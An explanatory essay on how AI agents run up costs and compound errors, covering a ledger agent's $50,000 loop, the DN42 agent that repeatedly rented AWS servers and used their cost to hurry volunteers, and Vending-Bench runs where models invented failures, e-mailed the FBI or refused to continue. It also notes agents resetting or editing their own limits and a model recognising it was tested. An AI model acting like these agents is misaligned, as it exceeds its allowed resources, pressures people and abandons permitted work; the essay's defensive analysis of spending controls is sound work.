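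The programming blog tianpan.co (2026) treats the agent loop as another retry layer and recommends at most two or three retries of an operation across all layers. It also describes a failure in which an agent hits a usage limit, keeps retrying and uses up the rest of its user's allowance. A total cap is sensible, but someone has to define when two differently worded requests are the same operation. It is easier to count by task, because the scaffold can attach the same task number to every call in a task, including those from helpers, and stop when the total reaches a limit. A service can likewise limit each customer's traffic without deciding which requests are repeats.

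As of early December 2026, no public incident report appears to trace a metastable failure to agents repeating or rewording failed requests. There is evidence, however, that agents strain services. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports that the code-hosting company GitHub began planning for ten times its capacity in October 2025 and had raised the target to thirty times by February 2026. This points to a large increase in ordinary requests, which can overload a service without any retries.

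GitHub's reports leave the role of agents uncertain. Its availability report for June 2026 attributes one incident to an "anomalous traffic pattern", and GitHub ended the incident by blocking that traffic. GitHub was considering changes to parts of the site that automated workflows share with signed-out visitors, but these workflows include ordinary scripts as well as agents. The August 2026 report lists five incidents amid continued growth.

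The clearest recent evidence of retries adding to an overload at an AI company comes from ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, demand exceeded the reduced capacity of one group of servers, and OpenAI turned off some retries "to prevent amplification" while it shed load. Two days later, a faulty update caused many servers to reject requests, and OpenAI reports that retries temporarily increased traffic. The service recovered within 20 minutes as the update finished and new copies of the software started, so these retries made the failure larger but did not keep it going.

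## Agents that kept calling the model: the $50,000 ledger run and the $47,000 conversation

A retry storm usually does harm by overloading a service, but if the service can handle the extra calls and charges for each one, the harm is financial. In a case published in September 2026, an AI agent at a financial company ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour while trying to correct a bad record. In a better-known story from 2025, for which the evidence is much weaker, two agents asked each other for clarification for 11 days, at a reported cost of $47,000.

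### A null value in the ledger

The first case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant that draws on its own field observations. Help Net Security covered the report under the headline *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026). *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case in more detail.

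An international financial firm was using an agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger. The agent could read and change the firm's internal billing databases. It came across a corrupted null value. A null marks a field as empty, and software that expects a number or a date there often fails. The agent called a formatting tool to handle the record, but the tool failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to force a correction, with no attacker involved. It made more than 15,000 "high-cost API calls" (paid requests to other software) and disrupted live transactions.

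These figures work out to about $3.33 per call and just over four calls a second. A plain agent loop waits for each reply before sending the next request, so a single loop would have to finish each call in less than a quarter of a second to reach that rate. That is very fast for a language model working on anything long. If each reply took five seconds, one loop would make 720 calls an hour, and making 15,000 calls in an hour would take about 21 loops running side by side.

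Many of the calls therefore probably ran in parallel. The agent may have started helpers or requested several actions at once. Retry code may also have multiplied the calls. With four attempts per request, the model itself would have made only about 3,750 requests. Churchill calls the loop "recursive", which could mean that calls set off further calls, but people also use the word loosely for any loop.

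The cost per call, $3.33, is also odd. At $3 per million input tokens, a typical price for a mid-range model, it would pay for 1.1 million tokens, more than many models accept in one prompt. Tokita, in *OpenClaw's $1.3 Million OpenAI Bill*, reports that the open-source project OpenClaw made 7.6 million requests in one month with 100 coding agents running at once, or about three requests a second at 17 cents each. A call in the ledger case cost nearly twenty times as much. Long answers from an expensive model could explain the difference, but so could a paid data service or a very large database query. Churchill does not say that the calls went to a language model.

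Churchill attributes the disrupted transactions to the agent's write access. This seems right. Four requests a second is light traffic for a billing database, so wrong or locked records are a more likely cause than overload. An agent that could only propose corrections might have wasted the same amount of money, but it could not have changed live records.

Churchill also argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem. That may be true of tests that imitate attackers, but an ordinary test that gave the agent a damaged record and made the formatting tool fail could well have caught it.

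Outsiders can't check the figures because Mandiant's client is anonymous. Mandiant sells security services, but it investigates incidents firsthand, and the sequence of events is plausible. The rounded totals show roughly how much was lost, but not what the agent was paying for.

### Two agents asking each other for more

In the second story, four agents built with the LangChain toolkit sent each other messages to help users research market data. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Agent A asked Agent B for help, Agent B asked Agent A for clarification, and neither had logic to break the cycle.

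A loop like this can run even if each agent ends its turns correctly. Agent A ends its turn by sending a message, which starts Agent B's turn, and B's reply starts A's next turn. A limit of ten steps per turn would not stop the loop, because each turn may take only one or two. The limit has to count steps across the whole conversation. Monitoring for crashes or slow responses would not help either, since every message arrives and every reply is well formed.

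According to Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, the account first appeared on the blogging site Medium, and the news site Tech Startups picked it up in November 2025. Okodi's *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working* identifies the engineer who shared it as Teja Kusireddy. ZenML traces it to GetOnStack, a company that was developing a platform for running agents safely. Data Party THU's condensed repost, *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, keeps the first person ("We deployed a four‑agent LangChain system in production") and ends by arguing for dedicated infrastructure.

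The many retellings add little independent support. PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops* compares several and concludes that they appear to share an original author. PolicyLayer found no named corporate victim and no conventional post-mortem, though it thinks the dollar figure is probably genuine. PolicyLayer sells limits on tool calls, Okodi is building a monitoring product, and Anhaia's article promotes a book on agents, so all three have a reason to repeat the story.

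Some retellings contain details that seem to come from later writers. Okodi describes an analysis agent that keeps revising its work and a verification agent that keeps finding new faults in it, but says the names are illustrative and the exchange is based on how such systems typically fail. PolicyLayer and Anhaia present much the same exchange as fact. Anhaia adds that the verifier sent practically the same request every time, so a program that compared each request with earlier ones would have caught the loop on the second pass. In Okodi's version, each revision raises new questions, so that program might never find a match. Neither detail is in ZenML's summary or the condensed repost.

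The reported weekly costs don't add up to $47,000 either. They were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which come to $25,658. Okodi attributes the remaining $21,342 to infrastructure and computing costs that the original account did not break out, but offers no evidence for this. The original account also describes a separate fault in which agents loaded whole sets of documentation for each request, which cost $1,350 a day instead of the expected $30. It is unclear from ZenML's summary whether the $47,000 includes this cost.

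The dates also suggest that the conversation did not cause the whole bill. If the team stopped the 11-day loop at the end of the fourth week, it began in the third, after costs had already risen sevenfold between the first week and the second. Growing use or the documentation fault might explain that earlier rise.

We can safely conclude only that an engineer with a product to promote reported an 11-day loop between two agents and a large bill. There is better evidence that agents get stuck this way. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises a study of more than 1,600 recorded runs across seven multi-agent systems. The most common failure was repeating a step (15.7%), and the third most common was failing to recognise when to stop (12.4%). Systems with an explicit verifier had fewer failures, so having one agent check another's work is a reasonable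 design if something limits the number of rounds. Kulkarni's *What Broke When We Let Agents Talk to Each Other* is a first-hand account of a similar incident, in which the developers had assumed that agents passing problems to each other would always settle on an answer.

### What a growing history costs

Neither case needs an unusual price per token to become expensive, because an agent loop normally sends its whole history again on every turn. Suppose the first prompt contains *c* tokens and each turn adds *a* more. Turn *k* then sends *c* + *a*(*k* − 1) tokens, and the total input over *n* turns is

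*nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

The first term is the cost of resending the opening prompt, and the second is the cost of resending everything added since. With an opening prompt of 5,000 tokens, 1,000 more per turn and a price of $3 per million, the totals are:

| Turns | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95,000 | $0.29 |
| 100 | 5.45 million | $16 |
| 1,000 | 504.5 million | $1,514 |

Going from 100 turns to 1,000 multiplies the cost by more than 90, so a short trial run is a poor guide to the cost of a long one. A developer who watches an agent finish in ten turns for 29 cents might guess that 1,000 turns would cost $29, which is far too low.

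Splunk's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI* says more simply that by step 20 the user has paid for the same history 20 times. This is true of the opening prompt, but the user has paid only about ten times for text added halfway through, which is why the formula divides by two. The model's output adds much less to the bill. Even at $15 per million tokens, 500 tokens per turn would add only $7.50 over 1,000 turns.

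Prompt caching and a limited context window can both reduce the total in practice. Providers often charge less for the cached part of a prompt. If that part cost a tenth of the normal price, the 1,000 turns would cost about $154. The history would also fill a 200,000-token context window after 196 turns. If the scaffold then drops the oldest text to make room, each further turn costs 60 cents, and the total for 1,000 turns without caching is about $540.

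In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave an agent a small app business, a bank account and unlimited tokens for 24 hours, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. The agent made 1,129 tool calls and used 320.7 million prompt tokens, or about 284,000 per call. The formula with the values above predicts 642 million tokens for that many turns, so either the agent's history grew more slowly or the scaffold trimmed it. The run brought in no new revenue and would have cost about $960 at $3 per million tokens without caching.

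By the same arithmetic, the $47,000 conversation was at least physically possible. At 60 cents a call, the fourth week's $18,400 pays for about 30,700 calls, or one every 20 seconds, which two agents taking turns could easily manage. But at that pace they would have filled their context windows within a few hours, after which the daily cost should have been steady. Eleven days at $18,400 a week comes to about $28,900. To reach $47,000, the loop would have had to speed up or spread, or the bill must have included something else.

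### Why an alert is not enough

In Okodi's telling of the 2025 story, the team was watching sign-ups and completed queries, and learned of the loop from an invoice. At $18,400 a week, the system was spending about $110 an hour, so a basic alert could have saved most of the money even if no one saw it until the next morning.

The ledger run cost about $830 a minute, too fast for an alert and a human response to prevent a large loss. Suppose an alert went out when spending passed $100, after about seven seconds, and an engineer needed 15 minutes to see it, find the right program and stop it. The firm would still have lost about $12,600. InfoQ (2026) reports that cloud billing data can lag a day behind the calls, so a real alert would probably have come later. Knight Capital's staff had a similar problem with a monitoring screen that showed positions only after the trades.

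Better models do not remove the need to limit losses. Researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) argue that improving a model can make a failure less likely but cannot rule it out, and that without a way to bound losses, people will sensibly give agents only low-risk tasks. Even if a better model makes a runaway ten times less likely, one that does happen can still cost $50,000.

### What a hard spending limit has to do

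A hard spending limit works much like the position limit that Knight lacked. Let *S* be what the run has spent so far, *R* the money set aside for calls still in progress, *m* the most the next call could cost, and *B* the budget. The program makes the call only if

*S* + *R* + *m* ≤ *B*

It can work out *m* in advance from the length of the prompt and the maximum length of the reply. For a prompt of 200,000 tokens and a reply of at most 8,000, at $3 and $15 per million, *m* is 72 cents. In outline:

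```
def guarded_call(run_id, request):
    worst = max_cost(request)
    if not budget.reserve(run_id, worst):    # S + R + m <= B
        stop_run(run_id)
    reply = provider.call(request)
    budget.settle(run_id, worst, reply.cost)
    return reply
```

The `reserve` line has to check the budget and set the money aside in one operation, or two agents could both reserve the last dollar. The `settle` line records the actual cost and releases the rest.

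Checking the budget before each call matters most when calls run in parallel. Suppose a run has spent $99 of a $100 budget and is about to start 40 calls at $3.33 each. If the program updates its total only after each reply, all 40 calls can start, and the run ends $132 over budget. If it reserves the cost of each call first, it blocks them all because only $1 is left. Anhaia's sample code charges the budget after each reply, while PolicyLayer recommends reserving the cost beforehand. Either method would have prevented nearly all of the $50,000 ledger loss. A $500 budget would have run out after about 150 calls, or roughly 36 seconds.

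A costly mistake is easier to make when deciding what the budget covers. Anhaia's code gives an agent a budget of $1 and ten steps, and creates both counters inside the function that runs the agent. That works for one agent. But if Agent A asks for help by starting the same function for Agent B, B gets a new dollar and ten new steps, and A gets the same when B writes back. The conversation could continue even though the code would limit each turn. In the outline above, every agent in a job uses the same `run_id`, so they all draw on one budget. The scaffold also has to keep that number when a program restarts.

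A counter that resets has a similar weakness. PolicyLayer's sample settings include a "total" cap of 500 calls per session, but the counter resets every hour, so it would allow 132,000 calls over 11 days. The settings also include a daily budget of 2 million tokens, which would have limited spending on model input to about $66 over the same period, at $3 per million tokens. A limit that resets can therefore work well if someone has checked how much it allows over the longest time the system might run unattended.

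The limit also has to be enforced outside the agent. Nothing enforces a sentence in the prompt such as "spend no more than $100", and an agent that can run commands may be able to change a limit stored in a settings file or reset the counters by restarting its own program. It might restart without trying to evade the limit, since restarting is a common way to fix an error. It is safer to put the check in a separate program that holds the password for the paid service, so that the agent can reach the service only through that program.

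Spending is only a rough sign that something has gone wrong, so a spending limit works best as a last resort. Churchill recommends that an agent stop and ask for help when it meets an error it can't resolve. In the ledger case, the bill could have been a few dollars if the scaffold had been set to stop after the formatting tool failed three times on one record. But such a rule covers only failures that somebody foresaw, and the agents in the 2025 story may not have had any errors to count.

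### Long jobs cut short

A hard limit also stops jobs that are going well. Okodi describes 50 steps per task as generous, which it is for answering a question. The agent in the Bottleneck Labs run averaged 47 tool calls an hour, so the same limit would have stopped it after about an hour. That might have been a small loss, since the agent made several legitimate changes to the app early on and then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. But an agent rewriting a large program could need thousands of steps and use all of them well.

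A large bill does not prove that a run is faulty. OpenClaw's bill for one month was $1.3 million, far more than in either case here, and Tokita presents it as the price of running 100 agents. Repetition is also an imperfect sign of a fault. Anhaia points out that a program looking for duplicate requests will also stop legitimate retries, and suggests that it stop the third identical request instead of the second when the action is safe to repeat.

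After its incident, Kulkarni's team tied the limits to the size of each job. A run can take at most three times as many steps as the original plan, and it pauses automatically at twice the estimated cost, whereas before the system only sent a notification. If a job was expected to cost $20, a runaway stops at $40, and a good run that takes longer than expected waits for someone to approve more money. The cost limit requires an estimate, which an instruction like "grow this business as much as possible" doesn't have, so the owner has to decide how much the attempt is worth.

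Pausing the agent is also safer than killing the program, if the scaffold saves its progress. An agent that stops halfway through correcting a ledger may have changed one side of an entry but not the other. Its owner needs either a record of what it has done or a way to apply each correction completely or not at all. Otherwise, running out of budget could leave the accounts in a worse state than the original null value did.

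## Actions repeated on every retry: the DN42 cloud bill

In May 2026 an AI agent preparing to scan a hobby network rented the same set of large cloud servers several times over. A model call is billed once, but a rented server is billed until somebody shuts it down. The agent's operator reported a bill of $6,531.30 for about a day.

### Five large servers and no connection

The main source is Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). Lan Tian is a network engineer, and DN42 is a private network where volunteers practise the techniques that internet providers use. On 9 May an account called JertLinc3522 introduced itself on the project's code site as a "friendly AI agent" and asked an administrator to register it. It said its user wanted an index of the network by the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire.

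Newcomers to DN42 register by submitting files to a shared code repository, but the agent's instructions barred it from writing code in repositories. A volunteer told it to ask its owner for permission. The agent asked and the owner agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance. The agent stopped to ask before editing a text file because a rule required it to, but it apparently had no such rule about renting servers.

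The agent then submitted its registration with a plan for hourly scans. InfoQ reports that it chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services. Together they could send about 100 gigabits a second, while participants typically have links of 0.1 to 1 gigabit a second. The agent called this "unobtrusive", but volunteers thought a $5-a-month server could do the job. They didn't object to scans in general, which are fairly common on DN42. Lan Tian explains that people usually announce them in advance, let others opt out and keep the rate reasonable.

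The agent rented the servers before anyone had accepted its registration. It reminded the volunteers several times that the machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". The agent used this expense to hurry the volunteers, though it was a good reason to shut the servers down. The registration was still waiting for approval when the operator stopped the agent, so the servers had probably never scanned anything.

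The volunteers caused some of the delay deliberately. Lan Tian describes a silent agreement among them to waste the agent's tokens and its AWS money. They gave it pointless work, including a website that listed participants' "happiness level". One volunteer sent it to a page of generated nonsense. The agent correctly reported that the page contained random words, but it left useless servers running.

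After about 24 hours, the operator noticed the card charges and stopped the agent. It had applied its deployment template repeatedly, creating another set of servers and supporting services each time. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

### What rests on the operator's word

Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as Kelly points out, the original messages either require a login or are missing from the public archive. Kelly was writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls on agents' tool calls. We therefore have to rely on Lan Tian's account of the conversation. Lan Tian got the size of the bill, the discount and the repeated template from the operator. Lan Tian's post also gives the bill as $6,531.10 in one place.

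There is some reason to doubt the operator's story. One participant thought that the first message did not sound much like an agent and that the talk of deadlines suggested a scam. About an hour after stopping the agent, the operator asked DN42's mailing list for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum to cover the bill, and so had a motive to exaggerate it. But the operator dropped the request when the volunteers refused, and later reported the discount, which someone inventing a bill would have had little reason to mention. The story is plausible, and the failure it describes is easy to reproduce with ordinary cloud tools.

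### One template, two names

The agent used CloudFormation, an AWS service for setting up many resources at once. The user writes a template, a text file that lists the wanted servers and other resources. As AWS explains, the service then deploys them together as a "stack". Each stack has a name, and the name determines what happens when someone applies the template again:

```
deploy(template, name="dn42-scan")      # creates five servers
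deploy(template, name="dn42-scan")      # changes nothing
deploy(template, name="dn42-scan-2")    # creates five more
```

The second line is idempotent, because CloudFormation compares the template with the existing stack and finds nothing to change. If the template has changed, CloudFormation normally updates the existing resources. In AWS's example, a small program has 512 MB of memory and the template specifies 256 MB. Applying the template reduces the program's memory rather than creating a second program.

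Deploying the same CloudFormation file under a new stack name creates all of its resources again. People often want this. AWS, for example, describes running several copies of a stack at once to give automated tests identical starting conditions. CloudFormation cannot distinguish a deliberate copy from a mistaken one.

The duplicates suggest that the DN42 agent used a new name each time or deployed in another region, where the same name would count as new. Nobody has published the commands, so the reason for the repetition is unknown. The agent may have lost track of its earlier deployments, or deployed again whenever it revised its plan in response to the volunteers' comments.

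### How an idempotency key works, and how a model defeats it

An idempotency key is the kind of label that Amazon's callers attach to actions that should happen only once. The service keeps a list of the keys it has seen:

```
def rent(key, template):
    if not orders.claim(key):         # this key is already in use
        return orders.result(key)
    result = create_servers(template)
    orders.save(key, result)
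    return result
```

Suppose a program orders five servers with the key `task-17-scanners`. The service creates them, but the network fails before the confirmation arrives, so the program sends the order again with the same key. The service finds the key in its list and returns the first result, which leaves the program with five servers instead of the ten it would have without the key. Like `reserve` in the budget code, `claim` has to check for the key and record it in one step.

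The method works only if the caller sends the same key each time it retries an order. Ordinary retry code does this, but a language model writes each request afresh. If it also chooses the key, it may write `dn42-scanner` the first time, `dn42-scanner-retry` the second and `dn42-scanner-final` the third. The service then treats these as three different orders and creates fifteen servers.

The scaffold should therefore choose the key. It can combine the task number with the purpose of the order, so that every request for scanning servers in task 17 has the same key, whatever name the model writes. Deriving the key from the template's text would be less reliable, because editing a single comment would change the key.

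A fixed idempotency key will also block a second set of servers that the agent really needs. The scaffold could handle this by capping the total, for example at five servers per task, and counting the existing ones before it allows another order. The agent would have to ask a person for a sixth. The cap would also catch near-duplicates, such as a second set with larger disks, which a key might miss if the model described their purpose differently.

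### A day without a bill

Even without these checks, the operator could have limited the damage by noticing the spending sooner, though budget alarms use the same billing data, which can lag a day behind. AWS updates budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, according to documentation that Kelly quotes.

Suppose a server like the agent's costs $2.20 an hour, which is roughly AWS's standard US price. A set of five then costs $11 an hour. If a loop creates a new set every *d* hours and never removes one, it will have created *N* = 24/*d* sets after a day. The first has run for 24 hours, the second for 24 − *d*, and so on. The total cost is

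11 × *d* × *N*(*N* + 1)/2

| New set | Servers after 24 hours | Spent in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| First set only | 5 | $264 |
| Every 6 hours | 20 | $660 |
| Every hour | 120 | $3,300 |
| Every 30 minutes | 240 | $6,468 |
| Every 5 minutes | 1,440 | $38,148 |

The 30-minute row is close to the DN42 bill, but probably by coincidence. The bill also included load balancers and other services, and the number of copies is unknown. At this price, the 30 servers a volunteer mentioned would have cost about $1,600 for a full day, so the other charges may have been large.

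Since each new set adds to the hourly cost, doubling the delay more than doubles the total cost. With a new set every hour, the loop costs $3,300 on the first day and about $9,600 on the second. A $100 budget would run out in less than four hours. If the alarm came 24 hours after that, the loop would have cost about $4,400.

AWS can also respond to a budget alarm automatically, for instance by blocking the account from creating more resources. But the alarm relies on out-of-date spending figures, so the block comes late, and servers already running would keep adding to the bill. *AWS launches FinOps agent for AI cost governance* (SiliconANGLE, June 2026) describes a new AWS tool that is supposed to detect unusual spending in real time. If the tool relies on billing data, it can't detect a charge before that data arrives.

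The same delay helps thieves. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 in model calls in one day.

AWS's activity log is much faster and records a request to rent a server within minutes. InfoQ therefore recommends alerts on these requests, especially for large machines. In the hourly example, an operator who received such an alert and shut everything down within an hour would have spent $11. But the operator would have to be awake to respond, and such alerts would be easy to ignore in a business that rents large servers all day.

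Refusing the request is safer. A company can forbid an agent's account from renting large servers, and AWS also has quotas on how many resources an account can use. Both take effect when the agent makes the request, so they don't need billing data. If an agent can have at most ten servers running, each costing at most one cent an hour, it cannot spend more than $2.40 a day on servers, however often it repeats the order. Kelly notes that such limits don't account for what a particular run has already spent. They also don't cap other charges, such as data traffic. A spending limit that covers only model calls would not have counted the cost of the DN42 servers.

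It isn't known whether the DN42 operator had set up any alerts. Kelly points out that the case is therefore evidence that no effective control was in place, not that a budget alarm failed. The operator planned to start again with a more restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits a second. The key could have prevented another large bill, but servers cost money even when idle, so the scanning limit would mainly have protected the volunteers.

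### Bad judgement and mere repetition

The agent badly misjudged the size of the address block it proposed to scan, which contains 2^120 addresses. A single standard subnet has 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. If each probe is 64 bytes long, a 100-gigabit connection can send about 195 million a second, so scanning that one subnet would take roughly 3,000 years. Adding servers could not have made the plan work. A useful index would have to start from the addresses that participants had registered or announced.

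Repetition requires no judgement at all. This script could have produced a similar bill:

```
while not registered():
    deploy(template, name=new_name())
```

The volunteers decide whether `registered()` becomes true, so creating more servers does not help end the loop. The script would create them whether the scan was well designed or absurd.

The two mistakes multiplied the cost. At the assumed price, the five servers cost $264 a day, about 1,600 times as much as a $5-a-month server, and the full bill was about 25 times that. Renting the large servers only once would have cost the operator a few hundred dollars, while duplicating a $5-a-month server 25 times would have cost about $4 a day.

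A more capable model would probably have chosen a smaller server, and the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better model might also have checked for existing stacks before creating another. But an idempotency key or a limit on the number of servers prevents the duplication with any model, as long as the agent can't bypass it. DN42's volunteers instead adopted a rule that only real people can take part.

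### Agents that start other agents

An agent can duplicate other agents as well as servers. If a lead agent misses the confirmation that a helper has started, it may start another for the same job, and both will make their own tool calls. If each agent starts five helpers, there are 31 agents after two levels (1 + 5 + 25) and 781 after four.

A limit on how many helpers run at once does not cap the total. If ten can run at once and each takes five minutes, a lead agent can run 2,880 helpers in a day. The scaffold also has to count every agent started for the task, including those that have finished.

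How much branching costs depends heavily on how long the helpers last. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by rulestack, describes a single prompt that ran for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived helpers used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens, or about 106 million each. At $3 per million tokens without caching, the whole run would have cost about $10,700.

Short-lived helpers can save money because each starts with a short history. Under the earlier assumptions about how history grows, one agent taking 1,000 turns processes 504.5 million input tokens, while ten helpers that each take 100 turns process 54.5 million in total. A helper that stays open for the whole job gradually loses this advantage as its history grows.

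The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the cost of OpenClaw's 100 agents at roughly $13,000 each per month. If a faulty loop started 100 agents at the same rate, and the owner learned of it from billing data that arrived a day late, the agents would already have cost about $43,000.

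## Errors that feed the next step: long runs in Vending-Bench

In a self-amplifying error, something false enters the agent's history, later replies treat it as fact, and the resulting actions produce more text that appears to confirm it. Each step can be reasonable given the ones before it, even as the run moves further from the facts. This differs from an error such as renting the same servers several times, which can happen while every message in the history is true.

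Some of the clearest examples come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which had language models run a small simulated vending machine business to test whether they could keep doing a simple job for a very long time. Backlund and Petersson work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents.

### Five runs per model

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It uses a search engine to find wholesalers, orders by e-mail and waits a few days for delivery. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula sets each day's sales based on the prices, the weather and the day of the week. The agent instructs a helper agent to do physical jobs such as filling the machine.

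The scaffold is a basic loop that sends the model the last 30,000 tokens of history and lets it store notes for longer. Many agent loops stop when the model replies without a tool call, but this one sends "Continue on your mission by using your tools" and continues. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored it on net worth, which is cash plus unsold stock. One person also did the task for five hours.

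| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

These models are long out of date, but the spread between runs is still instructive. Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. The other two must have ended between $476 and $500, so the three profitable runs averaged about $3,370. In the best run, the agent tracked its stock and noticed that sales rose at weekends, while in the worst, with the same model and instructions, it sold nothing. Later experiments have measured such variation between repeated attempts directly.

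### From a delivery date to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent had ordered stock, and on the expected delivery date it treated the goods as delivered and told the helper to fill the machine. The goods had not arrived yet, since deliveries could come later in the day, and the helper reported errors. The agent only had to wait or check the inventory again later.

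The model instead took the errors for a system failure. It also misremembered the rules and assumed the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the rule was about unpaid fees. It searched for a support team that did not exist, e-mailed an "Executive Team" about the imminent collapse, and then sent a notice that it was closing the business.

The notice had no effect in the simulation, so the $2 fee continued. But the history now contained a closure notice, and a charge to a closed business looks like theft. The agent e-mailed several imaginary departments about "unauthorized" charges, and then e-mailed the FBI about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime".

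At message 391 the model refused to continue because the business was "dead". The scaffold kept sending its reminder, and the exchange continued for nearly 700 messages as the replies grew stranger. In one, the model imitated an entry in a federal crime database, and in another it called the business "metaphysically impossible". The crime entry listed $24 as stolen, equal to twelve daily fees. The remaining $476 would have paid the fee for another 238 days.

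As in a retry storm, the trigger was brief, since the goods were probably in storage within a day. The error persisted because the scaffold returned the model's own writing to it as history. The continuing fee was good evidence that the business was still open, but by then the history contained several confident statements that it was not. A lower step limit would have reduced token use but not saved the business, because the model had already concluded by message 193 that there was a system failure.

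Most of the failures that Backlund and Petersson describe began with the same misreading of a delivery. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It e-mailed the supplier every day to threaten legal action, at first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's notice. Its claim for damages rose from $30,926.50 to $54,520.50, for an order that had cost $272.50 and had arrived after the inventory check.

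In o3-mini's worst run, the false belief about a delivery led the model to write sentences such as "I'll now advance the simulation to the next day" instead of making the tool call. The scaffold could not act on these sentences, and the agent made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages. Each failed reply probably served as a pattern for the next.

### Whether the memory was full

Backlund and Petersson concluded that a full memory does not explain the breakdowns. Once a history exceeds 30,000 tokens, the oldest part drops out, and an agent might then lose track of its business. But across nine models, the correlation between the day a model's memory filled up and the day it stopped making sales was only 0.167. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before.

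The correlation is weak support for this because it rests on nine averages and is heavily influenced by one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.81. Even the higher figure would not show that full memories cause collapses, since a model that writes a lot each day both fills its memory and uses up its 2,000 messages in fewer days. The gaps in timing are better evidence, because Haiku failed while its memory still had plenty of room, and Sonnet kept selling for weeks after its memory was full.

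When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, the agents with more memory did worse. They attribute this to models generally performing worse on longer inputs. Agents with less memory may also have done better because old mistakes dropped out of their history sooner, but five runs per setting are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Losing old messages from memory does not correct a mistake that the model keeps repeating. Haiku's memory filled after 32 days on average, yet one of its messages refers to a 124-day dispute. The original order had probably dropped out of the history long before then, but each day's e-mail added the accusation to the history again.

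Some runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote early on that its business had failed, then wrote a story about a despairing agent. Hundreds of messages later, it reread an e-mail about a delivery and noticed that the date was after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It had the helper try again and made some sales.

### Newer models

Andon Labs has since replaced the test with a harder one, described in *Vending-Bench 2*. A run now lasts a simulated year, some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and the agent is scored only on its final bank balance. The scaffold also has better tools for notes and reminders, so higher scores do not come from the models alone.

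GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol follows with $14,428, and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

The best models seem to have stopped collapsing. In 2025 every model used its tools much less after about 120 days, but Andon Labs now reports that the top performers use theirs at a steady rate all year. The scores are consistent with this. The margin on Astra's average is $1,074, and it would have been at least $3,000 if even one run had ended near $500. Weaker models can still fail badly. Grok 4.3 started with $500 and finished with an average of $35, though bad purchases rather than a false belief could have caused that loss.

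A belief that persists through a run can do harm even when it is mostly correct. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and recalled details from the original paper. It then correctly interpreted supplier failures and customer complaints as parts of a test. But it placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, and came 12th.

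Recent models also still make ordinary mistakes. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five of them a network of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with three runs each. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital. In one of them, Kimi K3 tried to restock from an order that had not yet arrived, much as Sonnet had, and the simulator rejected all 49 of its requests. The agent then ended the day and waited for the delivery.

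Models also repeated other errors. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when only three were left. It corrected the plan after the rejection, then made the same four impossible requests five days later. Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times, and the last order included 80 more units of an item when it already had 2,158. Four of the five models earned less than a simple rule-based program, which calculates its orders from current stock and recent sales and so can't be misled by its own earlier conclusions.

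### How a failed attempt could spoil the next

A wrong conclusion can also do damage when the agent starts the task again. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a mathematical model of this, called context contamination. An attempt consists of *T* steps, all of which have to succeed. On the first attempt each step fails with probability *ε*₀. If the attempt fails, its remains stay in the history, and each step of every later attempt fails with a higher probability, *ε*₁. The chances that a first and a later attempt succeed are then

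*p*₀ = (1 − *ε*₀)^*T* and *p*₁ = (1 − *ε*₁)^*T*

The agent fails overall only if the first attempt and all the later ones fail. The chance of success within *K* attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)^(*K* − 1)

If the history has no effect, *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₀)^*K*, the usual one for independent attempts.

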